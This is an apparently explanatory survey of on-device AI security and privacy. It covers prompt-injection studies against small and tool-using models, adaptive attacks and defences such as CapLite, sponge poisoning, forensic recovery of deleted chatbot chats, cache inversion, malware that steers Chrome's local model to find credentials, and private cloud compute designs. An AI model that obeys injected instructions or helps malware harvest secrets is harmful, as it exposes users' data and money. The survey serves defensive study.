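Test results conflict on whether the smallest models are most at risk. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tried 94 attack prompts, many already published, on ten small models. The prompts worked 71.3% of the time on Qwen3 1.7B and 62.8% of the time on Gemma 3 1B, but never on the six models with 3 to 7 billion weights.

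*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) found the opposite pattern in models that use tools. It tested 15 open models, 13 of them with 1.7 to 12 billion weights, on simulated tasks involving email, chat, banking and travel. An attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the attacker's task. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time on Gemma 4 E2B, 8.1% on E4B and 38.4% on the 12-billion-weight version. A larger model is probably better at carrying out any task, including an attacker's.

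### Filters against an attacker who adapts

Several layers of checks can stop most known attacks. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time without a defence and 41.0% with a content filter. Clearly marking which text the model should not obey reduced this to 23.4%, and the full set of defences reduced it to 8.7%. Most of the attacks that still worked were among the more sophisticated ones.

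An attacker can also keep rewriting an instruction until it works. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as web-browsing assistants on 1,024 tasks. The original hidden instructions worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and learn from each, the success rate rose to 30.66% against the most resistant model and 95.41% against the least.

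Attackers also succeed more often when they can make more attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% with the full number. The models tested are large and run on companies' servers, where the company can limit queries, but someone attacking a local model can make thousands of attempts unseen.

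Old test cases can also make a defence look better than it is. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of the selected older attacks worked even on an undefended assistant, because it used a recent model. Newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time. Two detectors each cut this to 7.5%, but the assistant completed 90% of its tasks with one and only 40% with the other. A model trained to ignore hidden instructions did no better than the undefended one. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests the test had only about 40 cases, so small differences mean little.

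### Limits that the model can't override

A stronger approach uses ordinary code to control what an assistant may do. In CapLite, the model plans its actions from the user's request before it reads any outside content. It can look up more information later, but it can't add an action that changes something. Before each planned action, code checks that every recipient, amount or web address appears in the request.

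Suppose a user asks an assistant to read Anna's message and send Ben a summary, but the message contains a hidden instruction to send the user's photos to a stranger. The plan doesn't include sending photos, and the code would reject the stranger's address anyway. If the user had instead asked the assistant to reply to whoever sent an invoice, the request wouldn't contain the address, so the assistant would ask the user to confirm it.

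Xu and colleagues compared CapLite with four systems in which the model writes some of its own security rules.

| Defence | What the model writes | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 16.66% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permissions | 4.85% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A plan of tool calls | 3.12% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
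| DRIFT | A plan and a list of limits | 1.54% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 0.14% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan, which fixed rules then check | 0% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

None of the 13,935 main attacks succeeded against CapLite, and neither did 272 attempts tailored to its design. Its protection doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, so rewording an instruction doesn't help the attacker. Removing either part of the defence let some attacks through. On eight of the models, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when the model could add actions after reading, and 106 succeeded without the final check.

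However, even without an attack, CapLite completed only 28.1% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for the undefended assistant. In 43% of the failures, the small model's plan left out a necessary action. Requests for confirmation, which the test had no user to answer, caused only 8% to 12% of failures. CapLite also doesn't check the wording of what it sends, so Anna's message could still make Ben's summary false.

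Developers can reduce the danger more simply by giving each feature only the tools it needs, a principle called least privilege. A summariser needs no tools, so an attacker who manipulates it can't make it send anything. Tools that only read can be dangerous too, because the web address a tool requests can carry private information to whoever runs the site. Attacks of this kind succeeded against undefended assistants in 85 of 168 attempts.

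The phone should ask the user before taking actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. Ordinary code should display the real recipient and content, because an attacker may have influenced the model's description. Asking works even if the attacker expects it, as long as the user reads the request. People who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading them, so the phone should ask rarely. It should also require the owner to unlock it first, since a flaw in Google's assistant once let anyone holding a locked phone send messages.

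### Draining the battery

Some attacks leave the answer correct but waste time and energy. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can train a model to waste energy on every input. Some accelerators save work by skipping multiplications by zero. The poisoned model produces fewer zeros, which could remove almost all of an accelerator's advantage. For example, if the number of zeros in 100 values falls from 60 to 10, the chip does 90 multiplications instead of 40, or 2.25 times as many.

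The effect of sponge poisoning depends on the chip. In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023), energy use rose on the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a phone processor, but changed little on the older Snapdragon 845. A developer should therefore measure a model's energy use on several chips before signing it. Repairing a poisoned model may take too much computation for most users, according to Cinà and colleagues.

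An input can slow down a normal model too. On the virtual iPhone that Agyemang and colleagues used, invisible characters increased the time to classify one phishing message by 67%, from 31.1 to 52.0 milliseconds. Language models can be slowed down more, because longer answers take more work to generate. For example, a message could trick a summariser into writing 20 times as many word fragments, 4,000 instead of 200.

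TrendAI, which sells security products, reports in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* that Chrome installs a 4.27 GB model on qualifying desktop computers and that any website with a secure connection can run it. According to TrendAI, Chrome doesn't ask the user's permission, show that the model is running or limit how often a site uses it.

Limits on time, energy and answer length work even when the attacker knows them. If a summariser stops after 300 tokens, a hostile message can make a normal 200-token answer at most 1.5 times as long. If apps and websites share one allowance, an attacker could still use it up and block genuine requests, so each should have its own. Strict limits can also cut off long tasks that the user wants.

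### A second check on a server

Some apps already need a server, such as a banking app that checks a customer's face. The server can run a different model, which the attacker can't copy from the phone, and block anyone who fails too often. The older method's 2% to 41% success rate in the REOM tests suggests that an attacker may still fool both models, but the attacker can no longer test unlimited changes in private. The server also has to check the image it receives rather than rely on the phone's verdict, which the phone's owner could change.

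This defence isn't suitable for every app. SafetyCore checks pictures on the phone to keep them private, and a server check would require sending them to Google.

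## What personal data does local AI leave on the device?

A local assistant can keep conversations on the device, as SafetyCore does with pictures. If no company holds a copy, hackers can't steal it from a server and a court can't order the company to hand it over. But the phone holds the only record, and the user may not know how much it contains. An assistant that answers questions about someone's life has to gather their messages, photos and appointments in one place. The assistant can also leave traces of chats the user thought were gone.

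### What an assistant keeps

A personal index undoes some of the separation that app sandboxes provide. It combines data from many apps so that the assistant can, for example, connect a flight confirmation with a calendar entry. Anyone who breaks into the index gets all of that data.

| What the assistant keeps | Where | Who may be able to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and chat history | The app's files | The app, malware with root access, anyone holding the unlocked device |
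| Searchable index of messages and photos | A database | The assistant, and the same attackers |
| Cached attention values | Memory, while the app runs | Malware with root access, a forensic examiner |
| Personal fine-tuning | A file of extra weights | The app, and anyone who copies the file and tests what it memorised |
| Logs and notification previews | System storage | The operating system, malware with root access, a forensic examiner |

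Computers often separate programs less strictly than phones do, so any program the user runs may be able to read the chat history. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, documented the prompt histories, configuration files and cached models that three popular tools for running language models leave on Windows and Linux machines.

An index can reveal personal information even if it contains no readable text or pictures. A photo app may store each face as a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same person. Someone with another photo of that person can calculate its list and search the index for a match. Park, Park and Kim tried this on the face index in Samsung's Gallery app. Their tool recognised 95.62% of the people registered in the index and 95.67% of those the user had permanently deleted.

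Deleting a database entry usually marks its space as free without erasing the contents. Fortuna (2026) warns of the same problem in browsers, where clearing browsing data often leaves recoverable pieces of AI sessions. System logs can also keep an app's data after the app is removed. In April 2026 Apple fixed a flaw that kept previews of deleted notifications. According to OODA Loop's *Apple Patches iOS Flaw Allowing Recovery of Deleted Chats*, police appear to have used the flaw to recover messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging app, after the owner had removed the app.

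### Recovering a deleted chat

In October 2026, a Georgia Tech tool called ORISA attracted attention for recovering deleted conversations with local chatbots. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, begins with Iris, an Android app that advertises its privacy. Iris left no chat record in its storage, but when the researchers deleted a conversation, the app only stopped tracking its location in memory. The data stayed there until a new conversation overwrote it.

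The memory held the conversation's list of tokens, which the model's vocabulary can turn back into text, and the cache of intermediate attention values that the model reuses as it generates text. ORISA can load both into a fresh copy of the same model and continue the deleted conversation, so an investigator can ask the model what the user told it.

A language model can use only a limited amount of recent text, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the app drops the oldest part, but that part may also remain in memory. In one test, the researchers gave a chatbot 100 invented facts. Only 14 were still within its window when they deleted the chat. The revived session, which had a larger window, recalled 26.

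The full evaluation covered ten apps, three models and two window sizes. ORISA recovered everything within the window each time, along with an average of 38% of the older tokens and 33% of the older cached values. The revived sessions yielded an average of 46 facts, compared with 27 still in the original windows. Those windows held only 256 or 512 tokens, a few hundred words at most. An app with a larger window would have less forgotten text to recover, but an investigator could probably recover more of the conversation in full.

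The recovered text is better evidence than the revived model's answers. Xu and colleagues asked the original and revived sessions 450 questions, and both gave the same pattern of right and wrong answers. The researchers argue that investigators can therefore treat the revived session's answers as credible evidence. But 150 of the questions asked for facts that nobody had given the model, and both sessions gave made-up answers to 26 of them, which shows that the revived session can reproduce the original's mistakes.

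ORISA also needs access that few attackers have. The researchers used a rooted Pixel 6, and they assume the app is still running when investigators seize the phone. They say police often obtain memory images with commercial tools and unpatched flaws. *Assessing the Forensic Viability of Android Memory Analysis Across Production Builds* (2026) explains why copying memory is hard on an ordinary phone. The standard tool for copying all of a phone's memory needs root access and a component built for the exact kernel version, which is often impractical when the bootloader is locked. The ORISA research also does not cover cloud chatbots, as Keverenge (2026) points out in *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted*.

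### Working back from the cache to the words

Someone who obtained only the cached attention values could recover the text. In a typical language model, the values for each fragment depend on that fragment and the ones before it. An attacker with the same model can try every possible first fragment, keep the one that produces the stored values, then repeat this for each later fragment. For a 200-fragment message and a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, this takes at most 20 million trials, compared with up to 100,000²⁰⁰ if the attacker had to guess the whole message at once.

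*Shadow in the Cache* (2025) studied this danger on servers, where companies usually encrypt the connection to the user but leave the cache unencrypted. A defence called KV-Cloak disguises the cached values with a reversible calculation. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), KV-Cloak's developers report that attackers could then reconstruct only random noise, and that the model lost almost no accuracy. On a phone, the secret that reverses the disguise would need its own protection, because malware with root access could otherwise read it along with the cache.

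Some leaks don't require reading the model's memory. *LLMs in Cloud* describes an attack by Gao and colleagues on models running locally. A model looks up each fragment of text in a large table, and each lookup leaves a trace in the processor's cache. Another program with no special access to the system can use those traces to infer which fragments the model handled, and use timing to infer their order.

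### What an app can work out from data it may read

Even without breaking into anything, an app can learn a great deal from data the user has agreed to share. To measure this, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app, Priva-See, and recruited 465 adults in the United States to install it.

Priva-See requested access to photos, contacts, location and calendar, plus reminders on iPhones. It selected ten photos likely to be revealing and sent them to a university's servers with the user's current location and up to 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries and reminders. Two large open models then generated guesses about each participant's private life, and the system showed the participant five, chosen for being sensitive, specific and probably correct.

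Participants rated 48.8% of the model's guesses accurate, another 16.7% somewhat accurate, and about 31% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. Most guesses concerned things like location, money and relationships, but 8.5% were about medical conditions, 4.5% about religion and 2.4% about politics. The model suggested a pregnancy based on one calendar entry that mentioned an ultrasound. It also correctly identified a participant's ADHD medication and a child's genetic condition. People who had never installed the app were exposed too, because their details were in someone else's calendar or contacts.

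The accuracy figures may overstate what the models can infer, because some guesses would fit many people, such as being a suburban homeowner on a moderate to high income. The models were also far too large for a phone, so a local model might do worse. But an advertising company could analyse thousands of photos over several months, whereas Priva-See analysed ten in about three minutes.

After seeing the guesses, participants were less comfortable sharing all four kinds of data, especially photos. In an optional final question, 52% said they would handle permissions differently, though the study didn't check whether they did. Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate guesses but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate guess made them uncomfortable, it was usually because the subject was private.

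Local AI could make this kind of profiling harder to notice. An app could analyse the photos on the phone, send its company only a few words, such as "probably pregnant", and still truthfully promise that photos never leave the device. Research has paid little attention to such inferences. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization*, found that 92% of the AI privacy papers they reviewed dealt with memorised training data or cryptographic protection for chats.

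### Malware that borrows the browser's model

Malware can use a model already on the computer. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, November 2026) showed that an intruder with an ordinary user's access could direct Chrome's built-in model to search the user's files. In one test, the model flagged 93% of the files that contained passwords or other credentials. When the other files were ordinary, 90% of the files it flagged did contain credentials.

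In a simulated break-in, the model found and set aside a secret key in 82% of trials (41 of 50) when the researchers gave it a numbered plan, but in only 60% when they gave it just a general goal and it had to plan for itself. The intruder could already read the files, and the model only helps sort them faster. Because the model works offline, it sends no traffic to an AI company that security staff could notice, and the intruder needs no account that the company could close.

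Google declined to change the behaviour the researchers reported. Under Chrome's security policy, Google assumes that software running as the user can do anything the user can, so the browser doesn't treat access to the model as a security boundary. Organisations can set one policy that makes the built-in AI features unavailable, or another that deletes the model and blocks new downloads, but both also disable useful features. Fleshman and Lucas advise people who don't need the model to turn it off. They want browsers to show when a model is running, as browsers already do for the camera, and to let administrators see which sites use it.

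### Keeping less and erasing it properly

An assistant can't leak data it never collects. A summariser can discard each message once it finishes the summary, but an assistant that answers questions about last summer needs a longer memory. Short retention limits what an attacker gets. If a user writes about the same amount every day, a 30-day history contains about 4% as much as a two-year history. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging an AI system's stored memory once nobody needs it.

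Data removed from the screen can remain on the device. Flash storage tends to write new data to a fresh location and leave the old copy behind, so an app can't reliably erase a file by overwriting it. Instead, the app can encrypt the data and later destroy the key. For example, an assistant could encrypt each day's chats with a separate key and delete each key after 30 days. All remaining copies of that day's chats would then be unreadable, including forgotten ones. The phone should keep these keys in its security hardware, because a stray copy of a key would make the chats readable again.

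Destroying a key has no effect on data already decrypted in memory, which is where ORISA found chats. To prevent such recovery, the app should overwrite the tokens and the cache when the user deletes a conversation. In Iris, the cache had grown to 19.48 MB after several turns, which a phone can overwrite in milliseconds.

The screen lock can protect the index from a thief if the phone discards the decryption key whenever it locks. Many files don't have this protection and stay readable, even while the phone is locked, from the first unlock after a restart until the phone turns off. Without the key, an assistant can't search old messages while the phone is locked, but it can still save new ones by encrypting them with a public key. The private key needed to decrypt them becomes available at the next unlock.

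Permissions could cover what an app infers as well as the files it reads. Radway and colleagues recommend asking for consent to infer sensitive traits separately from consent to read the data, and warning users what an app could learn. They also suggest that the phone's local model could flag a newly taken photo of a medical bill and offer to hide it. The operating system can enforce rules for a model it controls, but it can't stop an app from analysing data the app has already received. A stronger approach is to give the app an answer instead of the data. For example, an app that needs to book a meeting could check whether the user is free at three o'clock and receive yes or no, without reading the calendar.

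### Recall behind a locked door

Microsoft's Recall combines several of these defences. It takes frequent pictures of a Windows user's screen and makes them searchable. Microsoft postponed it in June 2024 after the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that attackers could copy its unencrypted database, then relaunched it in April 2025.

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new design, in which Recall is off unless the user turns it on. Recall encrypts each snapshot with a separate key and keeps the keys in a secure area that the Windows hypervisor creates. It also encrypts the search index and runs searches inside the secure area. To open Recall, the user has to pass a Windows Hello check, normally with a face or fingerprint, and access expires after a time. Users can exclude apps and websites, set how long Recall keeps snapshots, and delete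 any they don't want. A filter is meant to leave out passwords and card numbers.

Recall displays its results in a window outside the secure area. In 2026 Hagenah showed that malware running under the user's account could wait for the user to unlock Recall and then collect the decrypted snapshots and text, without breaking the encryption or the secure area. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that he could also extract screenshots and read some metadata without the Windows Hello check.

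Microsoft closed the case in April 2026 and said the behaviour was within Recall's documented design. That is consistent with its 2024 description, which treats the display program as untrusted. But Microsoft also wrote in that description that the time limit restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's login, and Hagenah's tool did ride along. Recall is much safer than it was in 2024 against a thief who has a locked laptop, but the improvement is smaller against malware that is already running.

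Collecting less data would help in both cases. Microsoft is testing Context Vault, an app that lets users add content by hand and takes no automatic screenshots, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*.

### Google's AISeal

On 7 October 2026 Google announced AISeal, which moves an Android assistant's personal data into a protected virtual machine. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, say AISeal should keep that data isolated even if an attacker takes over the main operating system. Maar demonstrated this attack on recent flagship phones, starting from an ordinary app.

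Several services can share one protected virtual machine, which takes less memory and power than running one for each. A database inside it holds the personal index in encrypted storage. Google's reference version uses AppSearch, Android's existing search library, but manufacturers can substitute their own database. An AI agent inside the virtual machine could look up the user's appointments and have a model summarise them. Outbound controls would release only the finished answer.

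That example requires running a foundation model inside AISeal, which Ang and Jiang leave to "future integrations" with AICore, the Android service that manages local models. Until then, an assistant that uses a model in the normal environment has to send it the relevant messages, and malware with root access could read them there. Moving the model into AISeal also raises the problem of accelerators, since Android's protected virtual machines have so far protected only computation on the main processor.

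| | Recall | AISeal |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Relaunched in April 2025 | Announced in October 2026 |
| Personal data inside | Screen snapshots and their index | An index of messages, events and activity across apps |
| AI work inside | Searches of the index | Agents, with foundation models planned |
| What comes out | The snapshots and text that the user requests | Only the final answer, by design |

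The outbound controls could give AISeal an advantage over Recall. Suppose an index holds 10,000 messages and each approved question releases one short answer. Malware that exploits an approved question would get only that answer, while Hagenah's tool could extract Recall's entire database. The limit works only if malware can't ask its own questions. An attacker who controls the main operating system might imitate the assistant's screen or the user's taps, so the protected virtual machine needs a reliable way to confirm that a request came from the user.

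AISeal's protection also depends on the hypervisor beneath it, which has passed a demanding security certification. Google says it will require Android manufacturers to use isolation of the same standard for various security functions. But the AI's answer still has to appear on the screen, where an attacker with root access may be able to read it.

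## What happens to privacy when the device asks a server?

Recall and AISeal protect personal data on the device, but many assistants sold as on-device AI also send harder requests to a server. An encrypted connection protects a request on its way there, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the request before a model can process it. The company that runs the server could then keep a copy, and its staff or an intruder could read it.

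### Sending half-finished work

In split inference, the phone runs the model's first layers and sends a server the intermediate values instead of the message or photo itself. The server then runs the remaining layers.

Those values can reveal the photo. Suppose the first layer takes two pixels and outputs their sum and their difference. If the phone sends 8 and 2, the server can work out that the pixels were 5 and 3. Later layers discard some detail, so several pictures could produce the same values, and an attacker looks for the one most like a natural photo.

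*Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) tested this on image classifiers with an attack built without real photographs. The attack reconstructed pictures from the values after 15 layers of ResNet-18. In another classifier, RepVGG, the reconstructions kept the general content of a picture through most of the layers and became much worse only in the last two. To hide a picture this way, a phone would have to run nearly the whole model, which would leave the server little to do.

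An attacker doesn't need the model's weights either. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) describes attacks that learn from pairs of pictures and intermediate values, then reconstruct pictures from new values without further optimisation. It also proposes inversion as a service, in which a second vision model analyses the recovered picture for a new task. A doorbell camera that sends intermediate values to a server to detect parcels may also be sending enough information for face recognition.

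Text is easier to recover because each fragment comes from a fixed list. Suppose a model represents "yes" as (0.9, 0.1), "no" as (0.2, 0.8) and "maybe" as (0.5, 0.4). If the phone only converts the word to numbers and sends (0.2, 0.8), the server can look up the word. If the phone runs more layers before sending, a server with the same model can still test candidates for one fragment at a time, as an attacker can with cached attention values.

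The phone could add noise and send (0.25, 0.7), but "no" would still be the closest match. Enough noise to hide the word would also spoil the answer. The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues reports that, for edge devices in general, altering the data takes little computation but protects it weakly, while encryption protects it well but takes a lot of computation.

### Which requests leave the device?

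Apple and Google therefore send the request itself and try to make the server trustworthy. In June 2026, Apple introduced five models built in collaboration with Google. Two run on the device, and three run on a server system called Private Cloud Compute.

| Model | Where it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Device | General tasks, with 3 billion weights |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's most capable devices | Speech, dictation and other tasks, using 1 to 4 billion of its 20 billion weights at a time |
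| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | General tasks |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and using tools |

Apple says the system analyses whether the device can handle each request. Apple's guides don't give the exact rule, but some features always run in the same place. According to Apple's privacy notice of September 2026, a local model ranks notifications, while the image generator sends the user's description to a server. The system also chooses which personal data the model needs. If a user asks when to leave for the airport, the request might include a calendar entry they never mentioned.

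Users can see what the device sent by exporting the Apple Intelligence Report. On a Mac, the report covers the last 15 minutes by default, so earlier requests won't appear unless the user has already changed the setting to seven days. It also lists requests to extensions, such as ChatGPT, which send data to another company and don't have Private Cloud Compute's protections. Web searches have their own privacy terms.

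In *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, Apple said it could keep transcripts of Siri requests for up to two years under a random identifier not tied to the user's account. Staff could review some transcripts and keep those longer. In June, Apple (2026) announced a rebuilt Siri that uses local models and Private Cloud Compute.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that some features need larger Gemini models than a phone can run, but it doesn't give a rule for which requests go to the server. The data sent may include sound from the user's surroundings, screen contents and messages that arrived with end-to-end encryption. Pixel owners can see these requests in their phone's Network Logs.

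### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design, which uses Apple's own chips. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone puts together the prompt, the name of the model and the settings.
2. A load balancer, which spreads work among the servers, offers the phone a small group of them. It doesn't know who is asking.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation. The server's software has to match an entry in a public log.
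4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers in that group can read it. A relay run by another company passes it on, which hides the phone's network address from Apple.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

Apple left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a server and inspect it. The servers have no general logging system and can send out only the types of records that Apple specified in advance. The keys that decrypt requests stay in each server's security chip. The server creates new storage keys whenever that chip restarts, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

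Encrypting each request for only a small group of servers limits the damage if an attacker breaks into one. If each phone chose ten out of 1,000 servers at random, one compromised server could read at most about 1% of requests. The attacker also couldn't easily direct a particular person's requests to that server. To do so by network address, they would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer.

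The phone still has to prove that it may use the service, ideally without identifying itself. Apple and Google both use blind signatures for this. In an example with very small numbers, every result is the remainder after dividing by 33. The company signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the third power.

Suppose the phone wants a signature on 4. It picks a secret number, 2, and sends 4 × 2³ = 32. The company signs this by computing 32⁷ and returns the remainder after dividing by 33, which is also 32. The phone divides that by its secret number to get 16. This is a valid signature on 4 because 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The company saw only 32, so when the phone later presents 4 and 16, the company can't tell which phone they came from.

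Apple may still record the approximate size of each request and answer, the features used and how long the work took, but it says it doesn't link these details to an account. Apple also says that if it can't use Private Cloud Compute, the phone shows an alert and local features keep working.

### Moving Apple's system into Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that Private Cloud Compute would also run on Google Cloud, using Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a ledger of the hardware, so that nobody can secretly add a machine that has been tampered with.

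The new system was due to get its full protections gradually over the summer preview. Apple's Mac guide for macOS 27 still describes only servers with Apple chips, so users who rely on it wouldn't learn that some requests go to Google's data centres.

### How Private AI Compute differs

Google's system also hides the phone's address, encrypts the request and discards the data afterwards. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues at the security firm NCC Group examined it for Google, and their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), traces a request through it.

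The phone connects through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly. The request reaches a front-end server running in a secure area of an AMD processor, and other protected servers pass it to Google's AI chips. Another server checks that the answer complies with Google's policies before it returns to the phone. User data stays in working memory throughout, and Google says administrators can't log in to the machines that run the model.

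Apple's and Google's systems differ mainly in who checks the servers. An Apple device itself checks a server's attestation against the public log. In Google's system, the phone has a public key built into its software and relies on Google to let only genuine servers use the matching private key. A central Google system called Borg Prime verifies each server's attestation and issues a pass, and a separate key store decrypts data only with a pass.

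Google as a whole could read users' requests by making Borg Prime issue a pass to altered software. Google promises that user data isn't available even to Google, but Anderson and colleagues conclude that the company unavoidably keeps this power because it designs the chips that process the data. The system is meant to stop a rogue employee, and they judge that it does this well.

Their argument about chips applies to Apple too. A public software log would not reveal a hidden circuit that copied data.

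### What outsiders can check

Apple publishes its server software so that researchers can look for flaws and compare it with the log. It also publishes some source code and offers rewards for serious findings. Google Cloud says it and Apple have open-sourced the software that hosts the new servers. However, Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish a version after logging it. A flawed or malicious version could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it, though Apple couldn't remove it from the log without being detected.

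In November 2025, Google's public ledger contained only hashes of its server software, which don't show what the software does. Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and auditors it had given access could check whether someone had compromised the system. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the software.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute, November 2025 |
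|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server's software | The user's device | Google's internal systems |
| What the public can examine | Server software, some source code and the log | Hashes of the server software |
| What the user can see | An exportable report | Network Logs on Pixel phones |
| Whom the user has to trust | Apple and the chip makers, plus Google's data centres for some requests | Google, AMD and the relay companies |

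The audit of Google's system took 100 person-days and produced 11 findings, none rated high or critical. Of the three medium risks, two could let an attacker overload the service, and the third could reveal who sent a request.

That third attack uses timing. A phone identifies itself to one Google server to get its anonymous token, then sends its request to another. If only one phone gets a token at 3:00 and one request arrives a second later, Google can match them. Google responds that with millions of users, there are many possible matches. Someone who regularly sends unusually large documents would still stand out. Anderson and colleagues consider timing the most prominent remaining privacy risk, partly because a single insider could attempt the attack with little chance of detection. Google and a relay company could also identify users by combining their records, for example under a court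 order.

Encryption doesn't hide the length of a request or answer. An observer could notice that a phone requests a summary whenever a message arrives, and estimate the message's length. Padding every request to a standard size would hide its length and, for text, add only a few kilobytes.

The auditors couldn't check everything. They relied on Google to demonstrate over a shared screen that crashing programs don't save users' data. They also excluded AMD's secure-area technology and the phone apps that use the service.

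### Attackers inside the data centre

That exclusion matters because someone with physical access to a server can defeat its secure area. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that records traffic to a server's memory chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. They recovered keys from Intel's and AMD's secure areas, including keys that sign Intel's attestation reports. An attacker with one of these signing keys could make an unprotected machine appear to be a genuine secure area.

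To guard against physical attacks, Apple photographs the parts of its own servers in high resolution before sealing them, and an outside observer monitors the checks made when the servers reach the data centre. On Google Cloud, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any part that could leak user data, so a forged Intel report alone shouldn't be enough to pass. Google relies on guarded buildings and hardened machines. Both companies also try to stop attackers from choosing whose data a compromised server receives, which makes an expensive physical attack less useful for spying on one person.

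### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the server, because the server calculates on encrypted data and never decrypts it. In a toy version, the phone encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of its secret key, 101. It decrypts a result by dividing by 101 and keeping the remainder.

Suppose the phone needs the sum of 12 and 30. It adds a multiple of 101 to each number and sends the server only the results, 719 (12 + 7 × 101) and 434 (30 + 4 × 101). The server adds them and returns 1,153. The phone divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 42, the correct sum, although the server received neither 12 nor 30.

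The same trick allows a private lookup. Suppose a server's table contains 7, 4 and 9, and the phone wants the second entry without revealing which one. It encrypts the numbers 0, 1 and 0 as 606, 304 and 909. The server multiplies each by the matching entry and adds the results to get 7 × 606 + 4 × 304 + 9 × 909 = 13,639. The remainder after dividing by 101 is 4, the second entry.

This toy version isn't secure because the largest number that divides both 606 and 909 is 303, which is three times the secret key. Real systems prevent this by adding a small random error to every encrypted number. The errors grow as the server calculates, and if they grow too large, the phone can't recover the answer. Systems therefore use very large numbers or repeatedly reduce the errors, both of which take a lot of computation.

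Apple uses a private lookup to suggest Genmoji, its AI-generated emoji. The phone derives keywords from common phrases the user types and uses them to fetch a ready-made picture, without Apple learning the query or the result. Apple's privacy notice calls the method private information retrieval and doesn't name the encryption used, but homomorphic encryption is a standard way to implement it.

A lookup suits this method because the calculation is short. The server has to process every entry, since skipping one would reveal that the user didn't want it, but for 10,000 short entries that is only 10,000 multiplications. A language model with 3 billion weights needs about 3 billion multiplications for each fragment it writes, or 600 billion for a 200-fragment summary, which is 60 million times as many as the lookup. In some steps, the model also multiplies encrypted numbers by each other, which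 makes the errors grow much faster.

Anderson and colleagues estimate that modern AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle, such as creating a digital signature. They conclude that practical inference will need unencrypted data for the foreseeable future.

Multi-party computation divides the trust among several companies instead. To hide the number 12, a phone could send 47 to one server and 65 to another. These add up to 112, and only the last two digits count. To multiply by 3, each server triples its own share and keeps the last two digits, giving 41 and 95. These add up to 136, which gives the correct answer of 36, and neither server has learned the original number. Additions and multiplications by known weights are easy this way, but other steps in a language model require the servers to exchange messages many times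 for each fragment. The servers also have to belong to companies that won't combine their shares. Anderson and colleagues consider this method less perfect than homomorphic encryption, and still infeasible for AI inference.

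## What does a complete layered defence look like?

Suppose a company is building a phone assistant that summarises messages and drafts replies. It takes a public language model with 3 billion weights and fine-tunes it on emails from customers who agreed to this. Most requests run on the phone, and harder ones go to a server. Another company makes a battery-powered camera that reports whether someone is at a warehouse door. Its model runs on a microcontroller, a cheap chip with a processor and typically a few hundred kilobytes of memory.

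Both companies have to protect training data, weights, inference and users. The phone can support most of the controls described so far, though some need the manufacturer's help, while the camera can support far fewer.

### The phone assistant

| Stage | Control | Threat | What defeats it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Differentially private fine-tuning | Someone recovers customers' emails from the weights | A privacy budget too large to protect anyone | Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 79.2% for Gemma 2 2B at ε = 5 |
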